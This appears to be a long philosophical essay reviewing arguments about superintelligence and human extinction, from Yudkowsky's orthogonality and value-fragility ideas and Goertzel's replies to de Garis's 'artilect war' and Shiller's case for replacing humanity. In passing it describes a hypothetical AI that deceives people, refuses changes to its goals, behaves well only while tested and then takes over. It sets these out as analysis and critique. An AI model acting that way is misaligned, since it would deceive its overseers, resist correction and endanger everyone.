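Yudkowsky replaced his early theory with the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom named this idea the *orthogonality thesis*. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, whatever the goal is.

The standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand ethics better than any philosopher, in the sense that it could predict exactly what people would approve of. It would use this knowledge when it needed to deceive or bargain with them. It also would not correct its goal on reflection, because it would judge any proposed change by how many paperclips would result. It would refuse to become an AI that cares about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

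Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares only about putting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The correct sizes are prime numbers, though the creatures never quite realise it. Some of them are confident that an AI cleverer than they are would naturally build only correct heaps. We can see that they are wrong, because we can recognise prime numbers and have no wish to heap up pebbles. A superintelligence might likewise understand kindness without wanting to be kind.

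The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce, so it could be true even if every AI that anyone builds turns out kind. To conclude that a superintelligence would probably be disastrous, Yudkowsky also needed a claim about how easily an attempt to give it good values could go wrong.

### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come reliably and in detail from human morality and from the standards by which humans improve their morality. He thought that human values are complicated, and also that losing a single one could ruin the future.

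His main example is boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except this one might find the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time, throughout all the space it could reach. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery but not care whether it had discovered anything, and would spend eternity feeling that it had just made a breakthrough. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he was not sure such a mind was possible.

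An intelligent being has to try new things to learn, but it doesn't need anything like boredom to do so, because a little exploration is enough. A person who moves to a new town and only cares about the food might try 50 restaurants, settle on the best one and eat the same meal there every night, since trying more places probably wouldn't be worth it. Most people would get tired of the meal anyway, because humans evolved a taste for novelty for its own sake, which an efficient AI doesn't need.

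The boring future is worthless only on some theories of value. Someone who accepts the total view and thinks that well-being consists only of pleasure should consider it extremely good, because each repetition adds as much happiness as the one before. Yudkowsky's example is therefore convincing only to people who think that a good life also needs variety, truth or achievement. Most people probably think this, but some of those who find replacement by happier machines attractive do not.

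Other readers disputed the claim that the value would disappear. One suggested that an AI could relentlessly pursue a single goal only if it dominated all others, and that competing AIs might create a richer world. Competition might well produce complexity, but as with Moravec's machines, it would preserve friendship or enjoyment only where these helped the AIs compete. Another reader cited *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's own story about aliens who inherit nothing from human morality but whose lives still matter to the human characters.

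The aliens are a fair objection to the essay's boldest sentence. Yudkowsky's own guesses in the discussion are milder. He thought an alien species shaped by natural selection was highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, had a medium chance of having a human kind of boredom, and was unlikely to have a sense of humour. For an AI that arose by accident from self-improving code, or from careless programmers, he lowered the chance of pleasure and pain to medium and the chance of boredom to low. If these guesses are right, a future that took nothing from human values might still contain some beings who could enjoy life, though it would probably be much poorer than one that people had planned.

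None of this favours *Homo sapiens* as such. Yudkowsky writes that he has no problem with a galactic civilisation full of strange beings who look nothing like him and whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, and he expects something like it if things go well. In a later interview he said his long-term aim was the survival and flourishing of "human-originating intelligent life" that does not lose its values. As his worry about Atkins shows, he also objects to killing people who want to live, however splendid their successors are. He objects to the paperclip maker because it would kill everyone and put nothing worthwhile in their place.

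Yudkowsky criticises people who think it narrow-minded to impose human values on the future and would let it develop without them. They expect exotic civilisations that they would admire. But wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a value that some humans hold and a paperclip maker does not. Someone who wants such a future therefore has to make sure that humanity's successors want it too.

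### Asking what people would want

If human values are too complicated for engineers to list, an AI could work them out from people instead. Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would predict what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

In the simplest case, a man asks for the left-hand box because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in the right-hand box. An AI that extrapolated what he wanted would give him the right-hand box instead of the one he asked for, because he wants the diamond. To do the same for humanity, the AI would have to extrapolate the wishes of billions of people, including on moral questions where knowing more might change their minds.

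The proposal keeps the sensible part of Yudkowsky's early theory, that a machine could help answer moral questions that are too hard for people. But the machine now looks for the answers in facts about human minds, and someone has to build it to care about those facts. The proposal also doesn't settle whether the biological species survives. The AI would help people become posthuman if nearly everyone would choose that on reflection, or protect their choice to stay as they are if they preferred that.

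Nobody knows how to carry out the calculation. People's wishes might not converge even if they knew everything relevant, and the result could depend on choices about the procedure, such as the order in which the AI lets people learn things. A machine that acts on what we would want instead of what we say is also somewhat alarming. Yudkowsky seems to feel this himself. He calls himself strongly individualistic and says that his most painful memories are of other people who thought they knew better than he did.

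### Goertzel's reply

By the end of its first decade, the Singularity Institute had reversed its purpose. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as lowering the risk from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve themselves and far surpass human intelligence. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who was on good terms with the institute and calls his transhumanist philosophy Cosmism, thought it had gone too far.

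In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), an essay that the transhumanist think tank IEET also published, Goertzel attacked the Singularity Institute's view that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is highly likely to bring about "an involuntary end to the human race". As he reconstructed the argument, an advanced AGI whose design had not been proved Friendly would probably improve itself very rapidly. It would then probably become one of the countless kinds of mind that do not fit with complex and fragile human values, and it would not keep humans around. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed, but he rejected the premises.

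His most persuasive point is that nobody builds an AGI by picking a mind at random. Engineers choose a design and can teach the system among people, much as parents teach a child. Even if many possible minds are hostile, we can therefore infer little about the mind a particular project will produce. He also expected a period in which researchers could study AGIs that were not yet dangerous, and he doubted anyone could produce the proof of safety the institute wanted.

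Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, took up the disagreement with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). They began by agreeing that involuntary death is bad, that technology can prevent it, and that humans could improve themselves by merging with machines. Both were transhumanists, and they disagreed about the odds.

Yudkowsky had, in effect, already answered the point about random minds in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Builders who did not know how to aim at a small target would tell him that he could not be sure they would miss. He compared this to a lottery player asking how he can be so sure they won't win. Good intentions do not improve a builder's aim unless the builder also knows which design features produce which values.

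Goertzel seems to have the stronger argument about the words "highly likely". The institute had not measured how far off target a careful project would be, and this can't be worked out from the size of the space of possible minds. But Goertzel had also accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, so he needed a positive reason to think that his own project would be safe. The chance to watch and teach a young AGI is a good reason only if its behaviour while it is weak is a guide to its behaviour when it is strong.

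### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95%.

The book offers a better answer to Goertzel than the lottery did, because it describes how companies actually make AI. To make a modern AI, engineers start with an enormous set of numbers, and an automatic procedure adjusts these until the system performs well in training. The system's motives are not random, but engineers don't choose them or write them down. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow such a system more than they design it.

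They use human evolution to show what can go wrong. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose desires, such as a liking for sweet food and for sex, usually led them to pass on their genes. Their descendants invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners, which let people satisfy those desires without the reproductive benefit. Similarly, an AI that performed well in training might have acquired motives that matched its makers' wishes only under training conditions. If it later became far more powerful than people, it could pursue those motives in ways that wiped out humanity, even if it hated no one.

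Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop the work everywhere. This would answer Legg's objection, because careless rivals would have to stop too, but it needs governments to cooperate on a scale that the younger Yudkowsky thought hopeless. A halt would not solve alignment by itself, and when an interviewer asked Yudkowsky what would come after one, he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that he hoped for something like the enhancement of human intelligence. He would still like people to become more than human, but before they build anything smarter than themselves.

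A hostile review in the New Statesman (2025) concentrates on Yudkowsky's associates and reputation. It mentions that the investor Peter Thiel gave his institute early funding, and it criticises the book for making him look respectable by leaving out his more extreme opinions, including "nuclear strikes on data centres". The complaint is partly fair, because a worldwide ban needs enforcement and readers should know how far its supporters would go. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war. That is drastic, but it is not a call for nuclear strikes. None of this is evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people.

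A much stronger criticism follows from Goertzel's earlier point that researchers can learn from weaker systems. No one supervised natural selection, so no one could inspect brains, anticipate contraception or correct the results before they spread. Engineers can examine a network, test it in situations that differ from its training, and retrain it when it misbehaves. If AI improves in steps, they can learn from each generation about the next, and they may be able to use systems they trust to check systems they don't. The comparison with evolution therefore shows that training can produce the wrong motives, but not that it will keep doing so when people are looking for the problem.

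Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the test that matters is the first one in which an AI could actually take over, and that no earlier test is quite like it. A system that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, and a developer who trains away every visible fault may be left with hidden ones. This is a serious reason to distrust reassuring results, but it supports great uncertainty better than an estimated risk above 95%, because it explains why the evidence might mislead us, not why the hidden motives would almost certainly be deadly. The difference matters to a transhumanist who expects to die of old age without AGI. Some people who are old or ill might want to build AGI at a 20% risk, but hardly anyone alive could hope to gain from it at 95%.

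## De Garis and Goertzel on risking humanity to build greater minds

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent the 1990s trying to build artificial brains in Japan, wanted people to create superintelligence although he did not expect to benefit himself. He thought he would die in the 2030s, long before anyone managed it, and feared that the results would kill his grandchildren. He supported the project because of what the machines would be. De Garis (2001) calls such a machine an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", in *The Artilect War*, a manuscript of the book he published in 2005. He had been writing about the subject since 1989, when he drafted the article published as de Garis (1990), *The 21st. Century Artilect*.

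### Three camps

De Garis predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects. *Cosmists* want to build them and accept the risk that artilects will exterminate people. *Terrans* want to prevent this, and would kill the Cosmists if nothing else worked. *Cyborgs*, whom Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls Cyborgists, want to become artilects by adding machinery to their brains.

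De Garis is a Cosmist with misgivings. He describes Cosmism as a religion that a scientist can believe in, but he has a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he asks whether his work makes him a monster. He continued the work, and wrote the book so that humanity could stop people like him if most people wanted to.

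De Garis's camps leave out some obvious positions. His definition of a Cosmist covers both people who would build artilects at a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and people who would build them if extinction were certain. Terrans accept no risk. Someone who wants to wait until the machines are safe enough fits neither description, although de Garis's own advice is similar. He thinks researchers should continue for another 30 or 40 years, while their machines are useful and not too clever, and that humanity should then decide whether to go further.

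### How much an artilect could compute

De Garis sets out the arithmetic most clearly in a 2008 paper with the same title as the book. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections, and each connection carries at most about ten bits a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ bits a second.

To estimate an artilect's speed, de Garis assumes that engineers will learn to store one bit on a single atom and switch it in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. An object that fits in the hand contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so it could process 10³⁹ bits a second. He rounds this up to 10⁴⁰, which is 10²⁴ times the speed of a brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid could reach 10⁵² bits a second, or 10³⁶ times the speed of a brain.

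De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020, because he extended Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two) to the scale of single atoms. Commercial chips still use many thousands of atoms for each bit. Heat is also a serious obstacle. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a hand-held machine that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off more than 100 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such a machine would explode if it worked like an ordinary computer. He relied on reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so could in principle avoid this heat, but nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near this powerful.

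Even if de Garis was too optimistic by a factor of a trillion, the hand-held machine would still be a trillion times as fast as a brain. The extrapolation gives some support to the claim that machines could far exceed us in raw speed, but it doesn't show that they would be more intelligent by the same factor. De Garis admits in the 2008 paper that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's speed but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing.

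Extra speed can also help surprisingly little. Suppose a computer has to find the best combination of items on a list by trying every combination. Each extra item doubles the work, so if an asteroid-sized artilect is 10³⁶ (about 2¹²⁰) times as fast as a brain, in the same time it could handle only about 120 more items than a machine as fast as a brain. A cleverer method might do far better, but that improvement would come from the method, not the number of atoms.

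### The forecast of billions of deaths

De Garis expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions, which he calls "gigadeath". He bases the number on a graph of deaths in major wars. In the 2008 paper, he puts the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, and extends the line to "billions" for an artilect war late in this century.

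De Garis's arithmetic is correct. If the Second World War killed 75 million people, the toll of major wars rose 75-fold between 1815 and 1945, doubling about every 21 years. At that rate, a major war in 2090 would kill about nine billion. But three wars are very few to base a trend on, and the result depends on which wars are chosen. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed about 20 million people by common estimates, as many as de Garis gives for the First World War half a century later.

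The graph also leaves out the years in which no such war took place. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive. The trend is therefore at most a guide to how deadly a great war would be if one broke out. Since nuclear weapons could already kill an enormous number of people, "billions" is not an absurd answer to that question. But the graph gives no reason to expect a war, let alone a war about AI. Nor does the total in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay named after de Garis's slogan, which cites about 200 million political deaths in the 20th century. (His 2008 paper has 300 million.)

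De Garis bases his claim that people will fight on the size of the stakes and on votes he held after his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe us out. He expected about 10% to say yes, but 40% to 60% usually did, even after he made the talks more frightening. People who choose to attend a lecture on artificial brains are hardly typical, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis himself suspects that most people would turn Terran if the danger became real, in which case the two sides would not be evenly matched. Even an even split would not make war likely, since many countries have been divided for decades over questions that people care about intensely without going to war.

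### What one machine is worth

De Garis writes that for Cosmists one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. That number, 10²⁴, is also the ratio of the speed of the hand-held artilect he describes to that of a brain, so he seems to measure worth by computing capacity.

If that measure were right, a Cosmist who simply maximised expected worth should be willing to kill everyone alive for any chance above about 1 in 125 trillion of creating a single artilect. That threshold is eight billion people divided by 10²⁴. De Garis says he is not the kind of Cosmist who would calmly sacrifice a billion people for one machine. When he asks himself whether he would continue if he knew that billions would die, he finds that part of him would and another part is repelled, and he does not resolve the conflict.

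The measure is also wrong for machines we already have. It would make a supercomputer that matches the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second worth as much as a person, yet nobody thinks it is murder to switch one off. Nor does a woman who thinks twice as fast as her brother have twice his claim to be rescued from a fire. Computing capacity may be necessary for some of the things that make a life valuable, such as understanding or friendship, but it is not the same as having them.

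Worth might still increase with capacity, but much more slowly. Suppose that each tenfold increase in capacity adds one unit of worth, and that a brain at 10¹⁶ counts as 16 units. An asteroid-sized artilect at 10⁵² would then count as 52 units, or a little more than three people, and it would take about two and a half billion such artilects to match the present human population. If worth depends instead on being someone whose life can go well or badly, an artilect might count as one individual, or as none if it is not conscious.

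A Cosmist could accept this and reply that there might be a great many artilects and that each could live for billions of years. On the total view, enough long and happy lives would outweigh everyone now alive, even if each artilect counted for no more than a person at any one time. This argument is much better than the one about computing speed, but it works only if the artilects are conscious and enjoy their lives. De Garis's figures give no information about either.

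De Garis also argues that the universe "wouldn't give a damn" if humans disappeared, because they live for about 80 years on one planet of one star among 200 billion in the galaxy. The same would be true of artilects. Even one the size of an asteroid would be tiny compared with a galaxy, so if being small or short-lived made humans worthless, it would make artilects nearly worthless too. If value depends instead on what minds care about, people matter because they care about their own lives.

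De Garis's best illustration is a story about an alien who visits the Earth three billion years ago and alters every bacterium so that none can ever evolve into a many-celled creature. There will be no animals and no Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis asks whether this is a tragedy, and compares it with a decision never to build artilects. Many readers will feel that something would have been lost, and the story does support the view that it would be good for greater minds to exist. But the rise of animals did not wipe out bacteria, and it did not wrong them, because as far as anyone knows they have no plans or fears. The story therefore does not support killing people to make room for greater minds.

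De Garis adds that we are too stupid to recognise whatever the artilects would produce in place of Beethoven's Ninth, as a mouse is too stupid to study relativity. That may be true, but it weakens his case. If we can't tell what artilects would value, we can't be confident that it would be magnificent rather than something closer to Yudkowsky's paperclips.

### Imposing the risk on people who refuse it

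De Garis gives the Terrans an argument, which he calls "Cosmist inconsideration", that does not depend on the value of artilects. If the Cosmists risked only their own lives, others might let them, but they would be risking everyone's. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared de Garis's idea that Cosmists might move away from Earth with Moravec's expectation that AIs in space would leave Earth alone for some time. De Garis's Terrans answer that distance would not fully solve the problem, because artilects could come back from a colony however far away it was.

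People impose risks on each other without asking. Planes fly over houses whose owners never fly, and a rule that everyone must agree to every risk would forbid nearly all activity. We accept such risks because they are small, most people benefit from the practice, and victims or their families can claim compensation. But if building artilects carried even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, that would mean 8,000 expected deaths, and a 1% chance would mean 80 million. If everyone died, nobody would be left to compensate. On the Cosmist view, the main benefit would also go to the artilects rather than to the people at risk.

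A vote would do only a little to justify the risk. If 51% of people wanted to build artilects, it would be strange to say that this entitled them to stake the lives of the other 49%, just as it would be strange to say that most passengers on a ship could vote to stake everyone's life on a card game. Young children could not vote at all. Requiring everyone's consent would in practice prevent artilects from ever being built, since somebody will always refuse.

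A ban also has victims who did not agree to it, if AGI would have cured people who will otherwise die. But the ban leaves them facing a death they already faced, whereas the builders would expose healthy people to a new danger. This difference justifies a strong presumption against building while the risk is substantial. It is less clear that it justifies a permanent ban if the risk became very small and AGI could save millions of dying people.

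The Terrans' complaint does not justify everything they might do in response. De Garis compares them to a householder who shoots a burglar, but the burglar in his example has already started killing the family. Someone who only argues for artilects has not attacked anyone, and a government can close a laboratory without killing its staff. De Garis's figures make war look like a poor defence. Among people now alive, a war that killed four billion would save lives on average only if the artilects would otherwise have had a better than even chance of killing everyone. The war would also have to permanently prevent artilects from being built, and De Garis thinks it would not, because new Cosmists would keep trying until they succeeded.

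### Goertzel's Cosmism

Ben Goertzel uses the word "Cosmism" for a gentler philosophy than de Garis's. The two men knew each other well. They edited a journal issue on artificial brains together and discussed the Singularity in a conversation presented by IEET. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, Dambrot (2011) reports that de Garis had run a laboratory at Xiamen University in China, where Goertzel was also a research professor. Goertzel chaired the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ at the time, and he later argued about AGI with Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist who had turned against AGI.

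In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel bases his philosophy on joy, growth and choice. He expects people to merge with their technology and wants minds to grow far beyond the human level, but he does not accept exterminating humans to achieve this. Growth alone might allow a greater mind to push a lesser one aside, but doing so would violate the choice of people who want to remain human and alive.

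De Garis is least willing to agree about merging. He calculates that if a few cubic centimetres of his atomic-scale circuitry were added to a brain, the brain would contribute only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the total computing. He says such a person would be an "artilect in human disguise", and that a mother who put a grain of the material into her baby's brain would in effect have killed the baby. He also thinks merging could prevent a war only if everybody did it at the same rate, and he is sure that millions would refuse.

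The calculation assumes that people would install the most powerful device possible and run it at full speed, but they might prefer to change slowly. De Garis himself imagines becoming 10% more intelligent so that he could appreciate string theory, then another 10%, before he asks why he should stop there. A person could stop there, or wait to see whether they still cared about the same people. As with Moravec's hybrids, competition might push people further than they wanted to go. That would be a reason for rules to protect slower minds. Such rules are easier to support with a philosophy that values choice than with one that values only the greatest mind.

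De Garis is right, however, that merging will not satisfy everyone. Goertzel's values also do not resolve the problem of consent. He was trying to build AGI himself, which exposed people to a risk they had refused, even if he was right that the Singularity Institute exaggerated it. A builder who hopes that nobody dies has better motives than one who thinks a billion deaths would be worth it, but both need permission from the people they put at risk.

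### The predictions in 2026

De Garis got several things roughly right. He expected researchers to raise the alarm first, some of them about their own work, and the public to become uneasy as machines got better at talking every year. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while their companies went on building more powerful systems. He also predicted that commercial interests and rivalry between the United States and China would make AI development very hard to stop, and they are a large part of why it is hard to stop today.

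De Garis was also partly right about the method. He built his own circuits by random mutation and selection, without understanding how they worked, and he argued that artilects made this way would be unpredictable. Companies now train neural networks by a different procedure, but the results are similarly hard to understand and predict.

His camps fit much less well. Most people who want to build AGI promise that it will cure diseases and make people richer, and few say that it would be worth more than the human race. Many of their opponents want useful AI and object only to superintelligence. Yudkowsky calls for a worldwide halt, as a Terran would, but he also hopes that people will become posthuman. De Garis did not foresee that someone could share so much of the Cosmists' dream and still be among the strongest opponents of building the machines now.

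De Garis expected an artilect war only in the second half of the century, so its absence so far is not evidence against him. He thought a worldwide ban would come first, after a series of accidents, but there is no ban yet either. He also thought a ban might fail because people could build artilects in their basements with nanotechnology, or in secret on an asteroid. The most advanced AI of 2026 instead comes from enormous data centres, which need specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. Governments can find these easily, so for now a ban would need much less spying on private homes than he feared.

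## Shiller's argument for replacing humanity and the case for favouring humans

De Garis measured the worth of a machine by its computing speed, and his Cosmists would risk the lives of people who had refused. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), does neither. He cares about how well artificial beings would live, and he wants humanity to make way for them without anyone dying early. But he still concludes that people should bring about the extinction of their own species. His argument has four premises:

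1. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those future beings are.
2. People will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that support humans would produce more well-being if they supported artificial beings.
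4. Humanity could die out at comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, people should end the human species and devote its resources to them. He calls the first premise the Future Beneficence Principle and the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller does not defend forcing replacement on anyone, and it would not require anyone to commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would shrink to one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants. Shiller also leaves open whether replacement is a duty. He thinks people may have a right to biological children,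 and claims only that replacing ourselves is the "good and decent" thing to do.

The argument therefore does not support building AGI at the risk of killing people now alive. However, the ban on force does not come from the Future Beneficence Principle. If the artificial civilisation lasted a million years, tens of thousands of generations would benefit, and almost any harm to one human generation, including coercion, would be comparatively small. Shiller therefore needs a separate rule against coercion, which means accepting that well-being is not the only thing that matters.

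### Whether anyone would benefit

Shiller defends the first premise by starting from a weaker principle that most people accept: we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves. Suppose a country burns coal for a century and leaves a hotter world. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive will be different from those who would have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, they can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Most of us still think the policy was wrong. Shiller infers that it was wrong because the country chose a future with less well-being over one with more, and that we therefore have a similar reason to choose a future with more.

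But there are other ways to explain what was wrong. Someone can think that future people have a claim not to be injured without thinking that they have a claim to the best possible lives. If a man buries a bomb in a park and it injures a child a hundred years later, he has wronged the child, whoever the child turns out to be, but he would have wronged nobody by failing to build a playground there.

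Shiller's second argument is that most large policies have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, nearly every policy would be forbidden. This shows that benefits to future people count for something, but not that they count for enough to justify ending a species.

On a narrow person-affecting view, the first premise fails because the artificial beings would lose nothing if people never created them, while people who wanted human grandchildren would lose something if humanity died out. A wide person-affecting view supports part of Shiller's argument. If a couple will have one child either way, and an artificial child would have a much better life than a human one, the wide view favours the artificial child. But it doesn't count the happiness of additional beings as a reason to create them. If the resources that support one person could support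 four artificial beings, only the total view counts the extra three as a reason for replacement.

The fourth premise, about cost, also looks doubtful. Many people consider their children the most important part of their lives, and some would not accept an artificial child as a substitute. Shiller would let them have biological children, but then the species would probably not die out. Suppose 99% of people chose artificial children and the other 1%, about 80 million people, kept having three biological children per couple. If their descendants did the same, there would be eight billion humans again after about 12 generations. Replacing humanity without force would require nearly everyone to agree, in every generation. Otherwise humans and machines would live side by side.

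### Whether the replacements would live well

The second premise assumes that engineers will be able to make conscious minds. Shiller argues only briefly that they will, on the grounds that artificial devices already perform some of the functions of neurons, so the right combination of them could probably behave as we do. We would then have the same kind of evidence that it has experiences as we have for animals. He accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had succeeded.

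This doubt is more troubling than he suggests, because extinction is permanent. Suppose a world of artificial beings would contain four times as much well-being as a human world if the beings are conscious, and none if they are not. Someone who maximised expected well-being would replace humanity if the chance of consciousness were above 25%. At 30%, they would go ahead despite a 70% chance that nobody left on the planet would feel anything. Most people would want to be much surer, and they could wait, because humanity could still choose replacement later.

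Shiller also assumes that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not these made them happy, so we age, want things we can't have, and are often cruel. He thinks engineers could make beings who are wise, caring and always healthy. If some imperfection, such as a gambling problem, turned out to make a life better, they could add the right amount of it.

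No company has anything like this control over an AI today. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, training produces motives that engineers don't choose or write down. Shiller's premise is about what will one day be possible, so present difficulties do not refute it. But his thesis applies only once people can design such lives, so someone who accepts it has a reason to solve alignment first.

Transhumanists also object that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller answers that human bodies are hard to repair because nobody designed them to be repaired. Genes also interact with the environment in complicated ways, so removing one flaw may cause a bigger problem elsewhere. Even perfect humans would need food and a lot of space.

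The point about food and space does not apply to uploads, who would need no farmland. If uploading works and preserves the person, people now alive could become the efficient, long-lived beings Shiller describes. On a person-affecting view, that would be better than replacement because existing people would benefit. Shiller's case is therefore strongest if engineers can make new conscious minds but cannot upload or greatly improve existing ones.

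### Room for both

Shiller needs the third premise to explain why humans would have to disappear, since adding happy machines to the world does not by itself require removing anyone. Shiller appeals to efficiency, but this supports a much weaker conclusion than extinction.

Suppose the Earth could support either ten billion humans, each with a well-being of 5, or 40 billion artificial beings, each with a well-being of 9. Total well-being would be 50 billion in the first case and 360 billion in the second. If humans kept 1% of the resources, there would be 100 million of them and the combined total would be 356.9 billion, so keeping the species would lower the total by less than 1%.

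Shiller accepts something like this when he considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, but he allows that small communities with a "token number" of humans would fit the spirit of his proposal. With that concession, his argument supports shrinking humanity rather than ending it.

Nick Bostrom proposed a more generous division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains the problem that led to it. Suppose the true morality is that pleasure is good, suffering is bad and nothing else matters. The best use of any matter is then to turn it into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very far from that. If a superintelligence would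 discover the true morality and obey it, building one would doom us. If it would instead keep the goals its designers gave it, the designers would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

Bostrom's compromise is to convert almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep one preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could live and develop into posthumans. About a hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure. The preserve would also give humans a future of their own, which is much better for them than Shiller's token community, whose few members would exist for the sake of variety, like pandas in a zoo.

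A strict believer in the total view has to reject both reserves. In the example above, the 1% set aside for humans could instead have added as much well-being as about 340 million artificial lives. Reserving a whole galaxy would sacrifice far more. Anyone who finds it outrageous to refuse humanity one galaxy in a hundred billion probably thinks something besides total well-being matters.

The arrangement would be hard to make last, because humans in a reserve would depend, like Moravec's pensioners, on the good behaviour of beings far more powerful than they are. Sharing might be easier than Shiller's emphasis on the Earth suggests, since machines can work in places where humans cannot live. But coexistence is safe only if the machines want it or cannot prevent it, which again depends on alignment.

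### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Shiller thinks that people resist his conclusion largely because they are attached to their own kind, which he compares to bias in favour of one's sex or race. Such a bias is usually called speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism in an argument about AI.

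*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), places the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, California, in July 2015. The reporters interviewed two people who attended. As other guests listened, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", an insult Musk later described as "the last straw".

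Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the argument two years earlier. *The control key* (2023), an extract published in Time, places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises the version in Isaacson's book, in which Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and that nobody should let it go out. When Page called him "specist", Musk said he was indeed pro-human.

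Musk gave the later date, 2015, when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded. He also told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI started in late 2015, so a quarrel that July could have been the immediate cause, while one in 2013 would have been too early. Both dates may be right, because Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI with Page almost obsessively.

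In his testimony, Musk also attributed a much more extreme opinion to Page. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes Musk as saying that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. The only evidence for this is Musk's word, and he had fallen out with Page and his case depended partly on OpenAI's idealistic origins. In the Times report, Page expects humans to merge with machines, which is quite different from welcoming their deaths.

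Whatever Page said, the charge of speciesism fits only one of the answers that Isaacson attributes to Musk: that he is pro-human, which means preferring a particular kind of being. Wanting the light of consciousness to continue doesn't require favouring any species, since a conscious machine would keep it going.

Opposing speciesism also does not commit anyone to accepting human extinction. If species is irrelevant, a human's wish to go on living counts as much as a machine's. Saying that the deaths of eight billion people would be fine because machines survived would give human interests no weight, which would be a serious case of speciesism unless there were some other reason to ignore those interests.

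### Reasons to favour one's own kind

Most people who want humanity to continue think they are entitled to care about humans even though they do not believe humans are the most valuable beings in the universe. The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006.

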